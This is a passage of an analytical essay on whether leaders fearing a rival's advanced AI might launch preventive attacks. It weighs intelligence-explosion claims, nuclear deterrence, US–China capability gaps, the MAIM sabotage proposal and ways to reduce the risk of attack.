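Leaders would feel Levy's preventive motive strongly only if they expected a rival's AI to cause a fast, large and lasting shift in military power, and expected the rival to exploit it. Such a shift is harder to predict with AI than with nuclear weapons. A government that discovers a rival's secret reactor knows roughly what the rival would gain from a bomb, but nobody has yet built the AI systems that people fear most.

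Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of them.

### How could AI shift power so quickly?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that advanced AI could alter the strategic balance much as nuclear weapons did. The shift would be fast because AI could take over AI research. They imagine a system that does this research at about 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They call this process an "intelligence recursion", or an "intelligence explosion" if it doesn't quickly level off.

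A speed-up like this could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and each country's research becomes ten times faster once its systems reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and makes five years' worth of ordinary progress in the six months before the other country speeds up. They are still six months apart in time, but the gap between their systems is now ten times as large. That gap lasts unless the leader's progress levels off, in which case the other country catches up within six months.

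Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, perhaps with far better drones or a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure. At the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", AI would also help it find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. They think the first state to gain a strategic monopoly might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely, and that the attempt alone could tempt rivals to act before their window closes.

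There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say we are arguably seeing the early stages of an intelligence explosion, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half the experts gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

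But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its own research pace. Even a doubling would be far short of the tenfold speed-up in the example. This is one company's measurement of itself, and a feedback loop could still start later, but it is evidence against one already being under way.

Faster research also takes time to become military power. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained units and many small decisions by people who disagree. A government that correctly believed its rival's AI was improving very fast could therefore still misjudge how soon this would matter in a war.

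### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, who developed the commitment-problem explanation of war, doubts that AGI would shift power very far between nuclear-armed states. He explains why in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon infers that even huge economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To do that, the country would need either to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or to build a nearly perfect defence against them.

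The first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody could test together beforehand. If the strike depended on 1,000 separate steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only about 37 per cent. Fearon adds that AGI couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success, because there would be no real test data. The target could also make the strike harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. In a footnote, he passes on a suggestion that countries worried about AI finding their submarines at sea could move them to large lakes.

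He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. An attacker can overwhelm missile defences with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid them by smuggling bombs into the country.

One objection is that these countermeasures might come too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and is due to finish it in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated science, an adversary might find ways to defeat such systems faster than their owner could modify them. This is a good objection to relying on new submarines, but a weaker one to using decoys or moving weapons around, which a frightened government could presumably do much sooner.

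Another objection is that we can't predict what superintelligence could do. Rendall and his co-authors compare us to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if we imagine any capability the laws of physics allow, we can invent endless threats and have no way to choose a policy. He seems right that an argument for preventive action needs a more definite danger, but his reply doesn't show that there is no danger.

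His argument is weaker against dominance below the nuclear level. He accepts that the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize less important territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks an overwhelming advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly help conventional operations, at least for a while. A nuclear-armed state could threaten to escalate in response, but the threat would work only if its enemy believed it would risk nuclear war over the issue. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which losses a state would risk nuclear war to prevent.

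Such a limited shift could still cost a state bargaining leverage and so give it a preventive motive. Leaders might also fear a disarming strike even if one were technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of such a strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis, adding a preemptive danger to the preventive one.

### Would the lead last, and would the rival use it?

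In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine what other governments might fear about American AI. The most extreme fear is that the United States will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are far from sure that such an advantage is possible, but a government with this fear would have to believe that it is, that the United States is on course to gain it, and that the United States would use it to threaten that government's survival.

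Doubts about each step compound. A leader who gave each step an even chance, given the ones before it, would put the overall danger at one in eight. The leader might ignore a one-in-eight chance of a trade dispute, but perhaps not of a threat to the country's existence.

The fear should also be weaker if leaders think they will catch up, as British leaders did in the 1930s when they expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Stealing designs could shorten a rival's AI lead, and some analysts think espionage would make any lead brief. But the prospect of catching up only reassures a government that expects to keep its independence until then.

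The United States could promise not to exploit its advantage. But such a promise faces the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest think AI makes worse in two ways. The gains from breaking the promise could be so large that damage to America's reputation would no longer matter. And American leaders who are sincere today may be replaced, or may become more aggressive once they have overwhelming power.

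Foreign governments may also worry about companies that their rival's government doesn't control. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a system from Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go better than any human. These military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If officials in Beijing think the same way, an American company's announcement that it is close to superintelligence could alarm them even if the US government has no plans to use it.

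A government might also fear that its rival will lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. This fear could lead the government to consider the same countermeasures, but it doesn't fit Levy's definition because it is a fear of an accident. It also wouldn't depend on the balance of power, since a state that was comfortably ahead could be just as frightened of a careless rival.

### Would anyone recognise the threshold?

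AGI doesn't mark a clear military threshold the way a first nuclear weapon does. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". Companies may disagree about whether a system qualifies, and a government could learn that one does without knowing how useful it would be in a war.

Rendall and his co-authors think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which lowers the risk of preventive war. They think the danger would rise sharply if it became evident that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Such evidence could serve as a threshold, although a rival would have good reason to hide it.

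Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI arrives. Governments can count missiles, but they can't easily see progress in code, data and private computing centres, so they may assume the worst about a rival and conclude that waiting is dangerous. She compares this with the years 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps argues that reaching AGI quickly could be safer if governments can follow one another's progress. She also expects AGI to help leaders predict how a rival will react to their decisions.

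Kreps's argument conflicts with Levy's view that rapid decline is more dangerous. Speed would shorten the uncertain period, but it would also give a government less time to find allies or build up its own forces. Most of the benefit she expects seems to come from transparency, which a race might make less likely. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

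They also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, governments will have little time to agree on what they are seeing.

### Which country is in decline?

The United States and China could each see itself as the declining state. American leaders could focus on a shrinking lead. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that the performance gap was "effectively closed" in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. China also received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and installed more industrial robots than any other country. In October, China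 Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, so it had a reason to choose a flattering measure.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks Americans exaggerate China's advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips. Chinese-born researchers aren't leaving America in large numbers either. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Leaders who don't know how large a lead they need may treat any narrowing of the gap as a threat.

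Chinese leaders could worry, conversely, that they are behind and the gap is growing. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model ranked third in the world in July 2026, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) found it in ninth place by mid-September, after American companies had released newer models. The United States has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that these measures could increase China's lag from between three and six months to as much as nine months.

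These measures only partly resemble the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan's navy could not operate for long without oil, whereas China's armed forces don't depend on having the world's best AI model. Chinese companies also have a partial substitute in Huawei's chips, though these are much less powerful than Nvidia's.

China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", according to Rendall and colleagues, so its leaders may not believe that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. President Donald Trump has talked as if he believes this, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while insisting that the United States is ahead and will stay there. A leader who really believed both statements would see a great deal at stake but have little reason for preventive fear unless he began to doubt that his country was ahead and would stay there.

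The United States and China could both feel that they are losing ground if Americans focus on China's robots and patents while Chinese officials focus on America's chips. France and Prussia may both have felt this way in 1870.

### How large is the gap?

By the best estimates, Chinese models are months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into an index of general capability. In May 2026, it calculated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The difference was 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

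The comparison is only a rough guide to China's position. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but some are not, and neither country would publish a secret military system. The tests may also be misleading. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, so four months could be closer to eight. It also warned that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the companies hosting the open models may run them badly.

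Cyber capability is closer to what a military planner would worry about. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open-weight lag in cyber capability at six to seven months. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But a high score on a cyber test doesn't show that a model could break into a military network, especially one with no outside connection. The same skills can also help a defender find and fix weaknesses.

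Percentages can make the gap look very different. On an index where the best model scored 160, a model four months and 8 points behind would be only 5 per cent below it. In October, China Daily put the gap at around 3 per cent. In late November, on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 per cent. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and American companies had released better models, so the two figures don't show that the gap grew ninefold in seven weeks. But an official in either capital could easily find a number to support a fear of decline.

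None of these measures covers how many copies of a model a country can run or how well its armed forces use them. They also don't show whether a six-month lag would matter in a war. Such a lag might mean slightly worse software for half a year or, if research had sped up tenfold, a gap that would have taken five years to open at the old pace.

### Two leaders, the same evidence

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from RAND, describes six exercises in which participants advised an American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have built AGI and asked for government support. Given the same information, participants disagreed about whether being first would give a country a lasting advantage, and those who thought it would recommended a more aggressive response. Real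 leaders might be more cautious than people playing a game, but the exercises suggest that beliefs about AI's effects can matter as much as evidence about who is ahead.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Two leaders of the same country see that a rival is six months ahead in AI. Both think that if the rival gained a serious military advantage, their country would lose 8 units of security and bargaining leverage a year. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in the earlier bargaining example, losing 8 units a year forever is equivalent to losing 80 today.

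The first leader sees a 30 per cent chance that the rival will gain this advantage permanently and a 70 per cent chance that it will gain nothing important. The second is sure that the rival will gain the advantage but expects to catch up after six months.

| | First leader | Second leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival gains a serious advantage | 30 per cent | 100 per cent |
| How long it would last | For ever | Six months |
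| Loss if it happens | 80 | 4 |
| Expected loss from waiting | 24 | 4 |

The first leader's expected loss is much larger, even though that leader thinks the advantage will probably never arrive. If stopping the rival's project were certain to work and led to losses of 15 units, including any from retaliation, the first leader would favour it and the second would not. The first leader would decide against it only if the chance of a permanent advantage fell below about 19 per cent.

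New test results might not bring the two leaders any closer to agreement. If the gap grew from six months to nine, the second leader's expected loss would rise only from 4 to 6. The first leader worries about what will happen once AI research speeds up, and today's gap is a poor guide to that.

But the second leader could be mistaken. If the rival kept gaining new military advantages and stayed six months ahead each time, the country would always be in danger. Consecutive six-month losses, with no gap between them, would add up to the same 80 units that the first leader fears.

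Fearon's argument could change the first leader's mind even if the rival's lead kept growing. Suppose nuclear deterrence would limit the harm to 1 unit a year instead of 8. A permanent advantage for the rival would then do 10 units of harm, so even a leader who was certain it was coming would not accept 15 units of harm to prevent it.

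## Would leaders who feared a rival's AI attack it?

Leaders who fear a rival's AI may still not attack it, because an attack could fail or start a war that does more harm than the AI would have done. In their RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

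They reached this judgement by working out four variables and analysing three scenarios. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes the variables from the final version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what each strategy would cost
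- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The list is close to Levy's four expectations, and the study cites his 2011 article. But Levy asked how likely leaders were to win a war with acceptable losses, while Burdette and Demelash compare several preventive strategies. A government might reject an air strike as too dangerous and still order sabotage. In the final version, Burdette and Demelash also changed "preventive war" to "preventive attacks" when comparing the two motives, but kept the statement that war is unlikely. So their finding allows for limited attacks that don't lead to war.

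They think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever reaches it first. As Clark points out, a government that expects AI to spread slowly through economies and armies may feel it has time to catch up.

In the extreme case, leaders "might roll the iron dice" and attack. They would have to believe that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that an attack wouldn't escalate into a general war that destroyed them anyway. These beliefs are hard to hold together, because an enemy bent on destroying a state seems unlikely to accept an attack on its most valuable technology without retaliating. This is a good reason to think the risk is low, although Japan's leaders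 in 1941 show that desperate governments sometimes attack even when their chances are poor.

### Why would a monopolist attack?

An attack to preserve a monopoly could be more likely than an attack to prevent one and still be rare. With hypothetical chances of 3 per cent and 1 per cent, the monopolist would be three times as likely to attack as a rival trying to prevent the monopoly, but would still probably not attack.

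Levy's hypotheses suggest why a state that already has AGI might be more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. The state trying to prevent a monopoly is behind, so it would be attacking a rival with better AI, based on a forecast of what AGI will do. The state with AGI knows more about what it can do and probably has better means of sabotage. It also has a useful lead that it expects to lose, and Levy thought the preventive motive was strongest in that position.

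The closest historical case counts against this argument, because the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme while America had a nuclear monopoly. A country with AGI might have better weapons and intelligence than Truman had. But China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union then lacked, so an American attack to preserve an AGI monopoly could be far more dangerous.

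*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic about the race. It argues that racing to superintelligence carries a significant risk of great-power war unless a state's adversaries don't realise how important superintelligence is, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that preventive war is particularly plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others, which is the commitment problem again.

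These arguments conflict with Burdette and Demelash less than they seem to. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from the assumptions that might persuade the United States to race, including that governments understand what superintelligence would mean, while Burdette and Demelash allow leaders' beliefs to vary. A government that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack, and this exception for close races may also apply today, since by most estimates Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

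### Is MAIM a plan for preventive war?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the fear of attack to discourage an AI race. Under the regime they describe, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that bid aggressively for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might secretly degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or physically damage the data centres.

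Levy distinguishes prevention from preemption, but MAIM's supporters use both terms. Hendrycks and colleagues write about "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that states would threaten to sabotage projects "preemptively". In Levy's terms the aim is preventive, because the saboteur fears what a rival could do with a future system.

Whether carrying out the threat would count as preventive war depends on the method, because Levy reserves that term for military force.

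| Method | Does it fit Levy's definition of preventive war? | Could the attacker deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a training run through its software | No, because it uses no military force | Often |
| Agents planting a bomb at a power station | Doubtful | Perhaps |
| Bombing a data centre from the air | Yes | Almost certainly not |

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, lead author of RAND's *Striking First*, defines "preventive attacks" more loosely than Levy does, including cyberattacks and similar means as well as armed force. His definition is more useful for estimating how often governments might act on their fear of a rival's AI, while Levy's makes it easier to compare an attack with past wars.

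An air strike can also fall outside Levy's concept because of its motive. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that in 2023 the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Yudkowsky thinks smarter-than-human AI would be disastrous whoever built it. A government that bombed a data centre for this reason would not be acting on a preventive motive. The case for MAIM rests on both this fear and the fear of a rival's power, because it also calls for states to stop a rival that might lose control of its AI.

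### Would the threat deter?

The case for MAIM is that a state has little reason to start a project its rivals will wreck. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* compares this to the Cold War, when the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence. Debs and Monteiro's model gives the argument some support, since a state in it does not arm if it expects its rival to notice and attack. For MAIM to work the same way, governments must be able to see a dangerous project and stop it, and be willing to accept the consequences.

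In a 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that leaders would attack a rival's AI out of fear, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also prevent the attack. They feared that the two governments would watch each other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war.

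The objection that there are hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. A saboteur might only want to disrupt the leading project, perhaps without bombing anything. But several American companies are working near the frontier, so if one were stopped, another might take the lead.

Poor intelligence seems a more serious problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress reliably than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. In Debs and Monteiro's model, states can be mistaken about whether a project exists. Governments already know that the main AI projects exist, so they would be more likely to misjudge how far one had advanced.

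Hendrycks and Khoja answered MAIM's critics by repeating the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, states will threaten sabotage whatever scholars recommend, and the useful question is how to make those threats less dangerous. This reasonably answers the charge that MAIM is provocative, but it doesn't settle whether the sabotage would work. It is also uncertain whether states would react as predicted. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists as a premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. But according to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not currently see such a moment approaching.

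Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War comparison backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after a first strike, which made attacking pointless. Under MAIM, a state that successfully attacked its rival's project would gain an advantage, and the threat of retaliation against its own AI projects might not deter it. Mueller notes that a state losing the race could be quite willing to sacrifice its own weaker project to destroy its rival's stronger one. The threat of sabotage may therefore restrain the state that is ahead more than the one that is behind.

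Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more sceptical still. As an example of hype about military AI, she gives the idea that a rival's superintelligence could open a window for a disarming preventive strike. The idea could still affect the decisions of leaders who believed it.

### What would an attack achieve?

The value of an attack depends partly on how long it would delay the rival. Suppose a rival's AI project would take 12 months using ten equal data centres, and an attack destroys four of them at the start. If progress depends only on computing power, the project will take 20 months. But if the rival can replace the lost data centres after six months, it will finish in 14.4 months, so the attack delays it by only about ten weeks.

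A state six months behind its rival would still be behind after an attack that gained it ten weeks. A state only one month behind could take the lead by attacking, but it would also have a fair chance of winning without an attack.

A finished model is also much easier to copy than a reactor, and its owner can store copies in several places. An attacker who waits for proof that a system is dangerous may therefore destroy the building and leave the AI intact. An attacker who moves earlier has less evidence of what the system will be able to do. Israel had a clearer deadline at Osirak, where it had to strike before the reactor was fuelled.

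Besides data centres, Mueller's list of possible targets includes chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves, and people from researchers to investors. Chip factories may be the hardest to replace, and Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. But attacking factories there would hit a third party and might deprive the attacker of chips too.

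A war over Taiwan could lead to attacks on AI companies even if neither side had gone to war because of AI. Mueller points out that the United States or China might attack the other country's AI sector to coerce that country or weaken its economy and armed forces. A wartime strike on a data centre is therefore not necessarily evidence of a preventive motive.

Cyber sabotage may also achieve less than its planners hope. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had broad and sustained strategic effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. AI agents could do some of the experts' work, but the state with the best agents would benefit most. This would help a leader trying to keep its monopoly more than a laggard trying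 to prevent one.

Even a successful attack could make the rival work harder, as Iraq seems to have done after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. Private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, but IAPS expects the American government to take a more active role if China starts sabotaging AI projects. A Chinese attack on a few companies might therefore produce the kind of state-led effort that Chinese leaders should fear most.

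China may also have better alternatives to attacking. Mueller suggests that its leaders could be content to follow the Americans, copy their advances through espionage, and try to put the technology to better use. An attack would then disrupt the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could effectively control AGI built by a private company, which would give them less reason to see it as a military threat.

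### Retaliation and blame

Mueller argues that a physical attack could not cripple the American AI industry with only a few low-casualty strikes, and that no state could bomb the industry anonymously. The attacker would therefore risk war with a nuclear power. A small act of sabotage is easier to deny but probably achieves less. Leaders might still choose it because it looks safe, but Mueller warns that a small attack can grow into a major war.

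Rendall and colleagues think states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and cite American behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. The precedent is mixed, because President Kennedy accepted a serious risk of war in 1962 but chose a naval blockade over an air strike on the Soviet missiles. Leaders willing to run such risks over AI may likewise try threats and pressure before they attack.

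In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to study when the United States and China would sabotage each other. His simplest model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The invented payoffs below illustrate this, with the American payoff first in each pair.

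| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **United States sabotages** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China refrains from sabotage, the United States gets 8 by sabotaging and 6 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 3 by sabotaging and 1 by refraining. China faces the same choice, so both countries sabotage and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both refrained.

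Retaliation can change this result if the victim knows whom to blame. Suppose a saboteur loses an extra 3 whenever the victim identifies it. Sabotage is worth 2 more than refraining whatever the other country does, so it becomes the worse choice once the chance of being identified is above two-thirds. If the threat to retaliate is credible, better methods of tracing attacks could therefore protect AI projects without making the projects harder to damage.

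Root then adds new "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes to the model, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by punishing cheaters. Perhaps punishment is a weaker deterrent if players expect AGI to end the contest, since the winner would have little to fear afterwards. Cooperation is more likely when Root adds dangers that could grow over time, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

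### How could governments make an attack less likely?

A state can protect its AI projects, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rivals. Mueller expects governments to combine all three. Protection and threats of punishment make an attack less attractive but leave a rival's fear of decline in place, whereas reassurance tries to reduce that fear.

Protection could include defending data centres, hiding them or building spare ones. Burdette and Demelash also favour spreading AI development across several hardened sites. A government pays for most of this in advance, even if no attack ever comes, and may slow its own AI progress. Partial protection may just lead the attacker to choose a weaker point. Mueller adds that making success less likely won't deter an attacker who has very little to lose by trying. A hacker in that position may think a 2 per cent chance of ruining a training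 run is good enough.

Hiding AI projects makes them harder to hit, but it also makes it harder for a rival to tell how advanced they are. If Debs and Monteiro's result applies to AI, that uncertainty could make a mistaken attack more likely. Spare data centres offer some protection without creating the same uncertainty.

Threatening punishment may cost less, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But it is hard to convince an attacker that a limited act of sabotage would bring a serious response. A government can announce a red line, though Mueller points out that a rival also learns from a precise one how far it can safely go.

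Reassurance matters because leaders compare an attack with what they expect if they do nothing. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941. The United States could try to improve China's prospects by sharing technology or being more open about its own plans. It could even leave some of its AI infrastructure exposed to attack, so that a rival could punish it for breaking its promises. Leaving it exposed would conflict with protecting it, and the American AI industry may be too large and spread out to be convincingly vulnerable.

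Patell and Guest argue that adversaries might hold back from preventive war if they became more confident that the United States would not trample them, even if some suspicion remained. They claim only that American restraint deserves comparison with other options. It could work alongside anything that gives a rival hope of catching up in AI or gaining strength in another field.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely whether or not it develops AGI first. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

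If this proposal worked, an attack on American AI would achieve less, and the United States would have less to fear from coming second in AI. That could weaken America's own motive for a preventive attack, which most of the other proposals neglect. The proposal would do less to reassure China, whose leaders might see the new American countermeasures as a threat to their own forces.

Mazarr argues similarly for resilience but gives restraint a bigger role. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while they improve their intelligence gathering and keep investing in AI so that neither falls far behind. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

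He is optimistic mainly because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so he thinks no single moment will give one country absolute dominance. Slow change would give governments time to adjust, as it does in the bargaining models. But a promise not to attack would matter most if AI research suddenly accelerated, and that is also when it would be hardest to keep.

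Mueller also recommended that the United States and China look for common interests in reducing AI risks, and in September 2026 the two governments announced an AI dialogue. Talks could help officials explain an alarming accident or an unusual burst of activity before the other side assumed the worst, though they can't solve the commitment problem.

What governments and companies say about AI could also affect whether leaders attack. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but leaders who know little about it may fail to prepare for its other dangers. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. The American government would find this advice difficult to follow even if it wanted to, because AI companies have a strong incentive to make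 large claims to attract investment.
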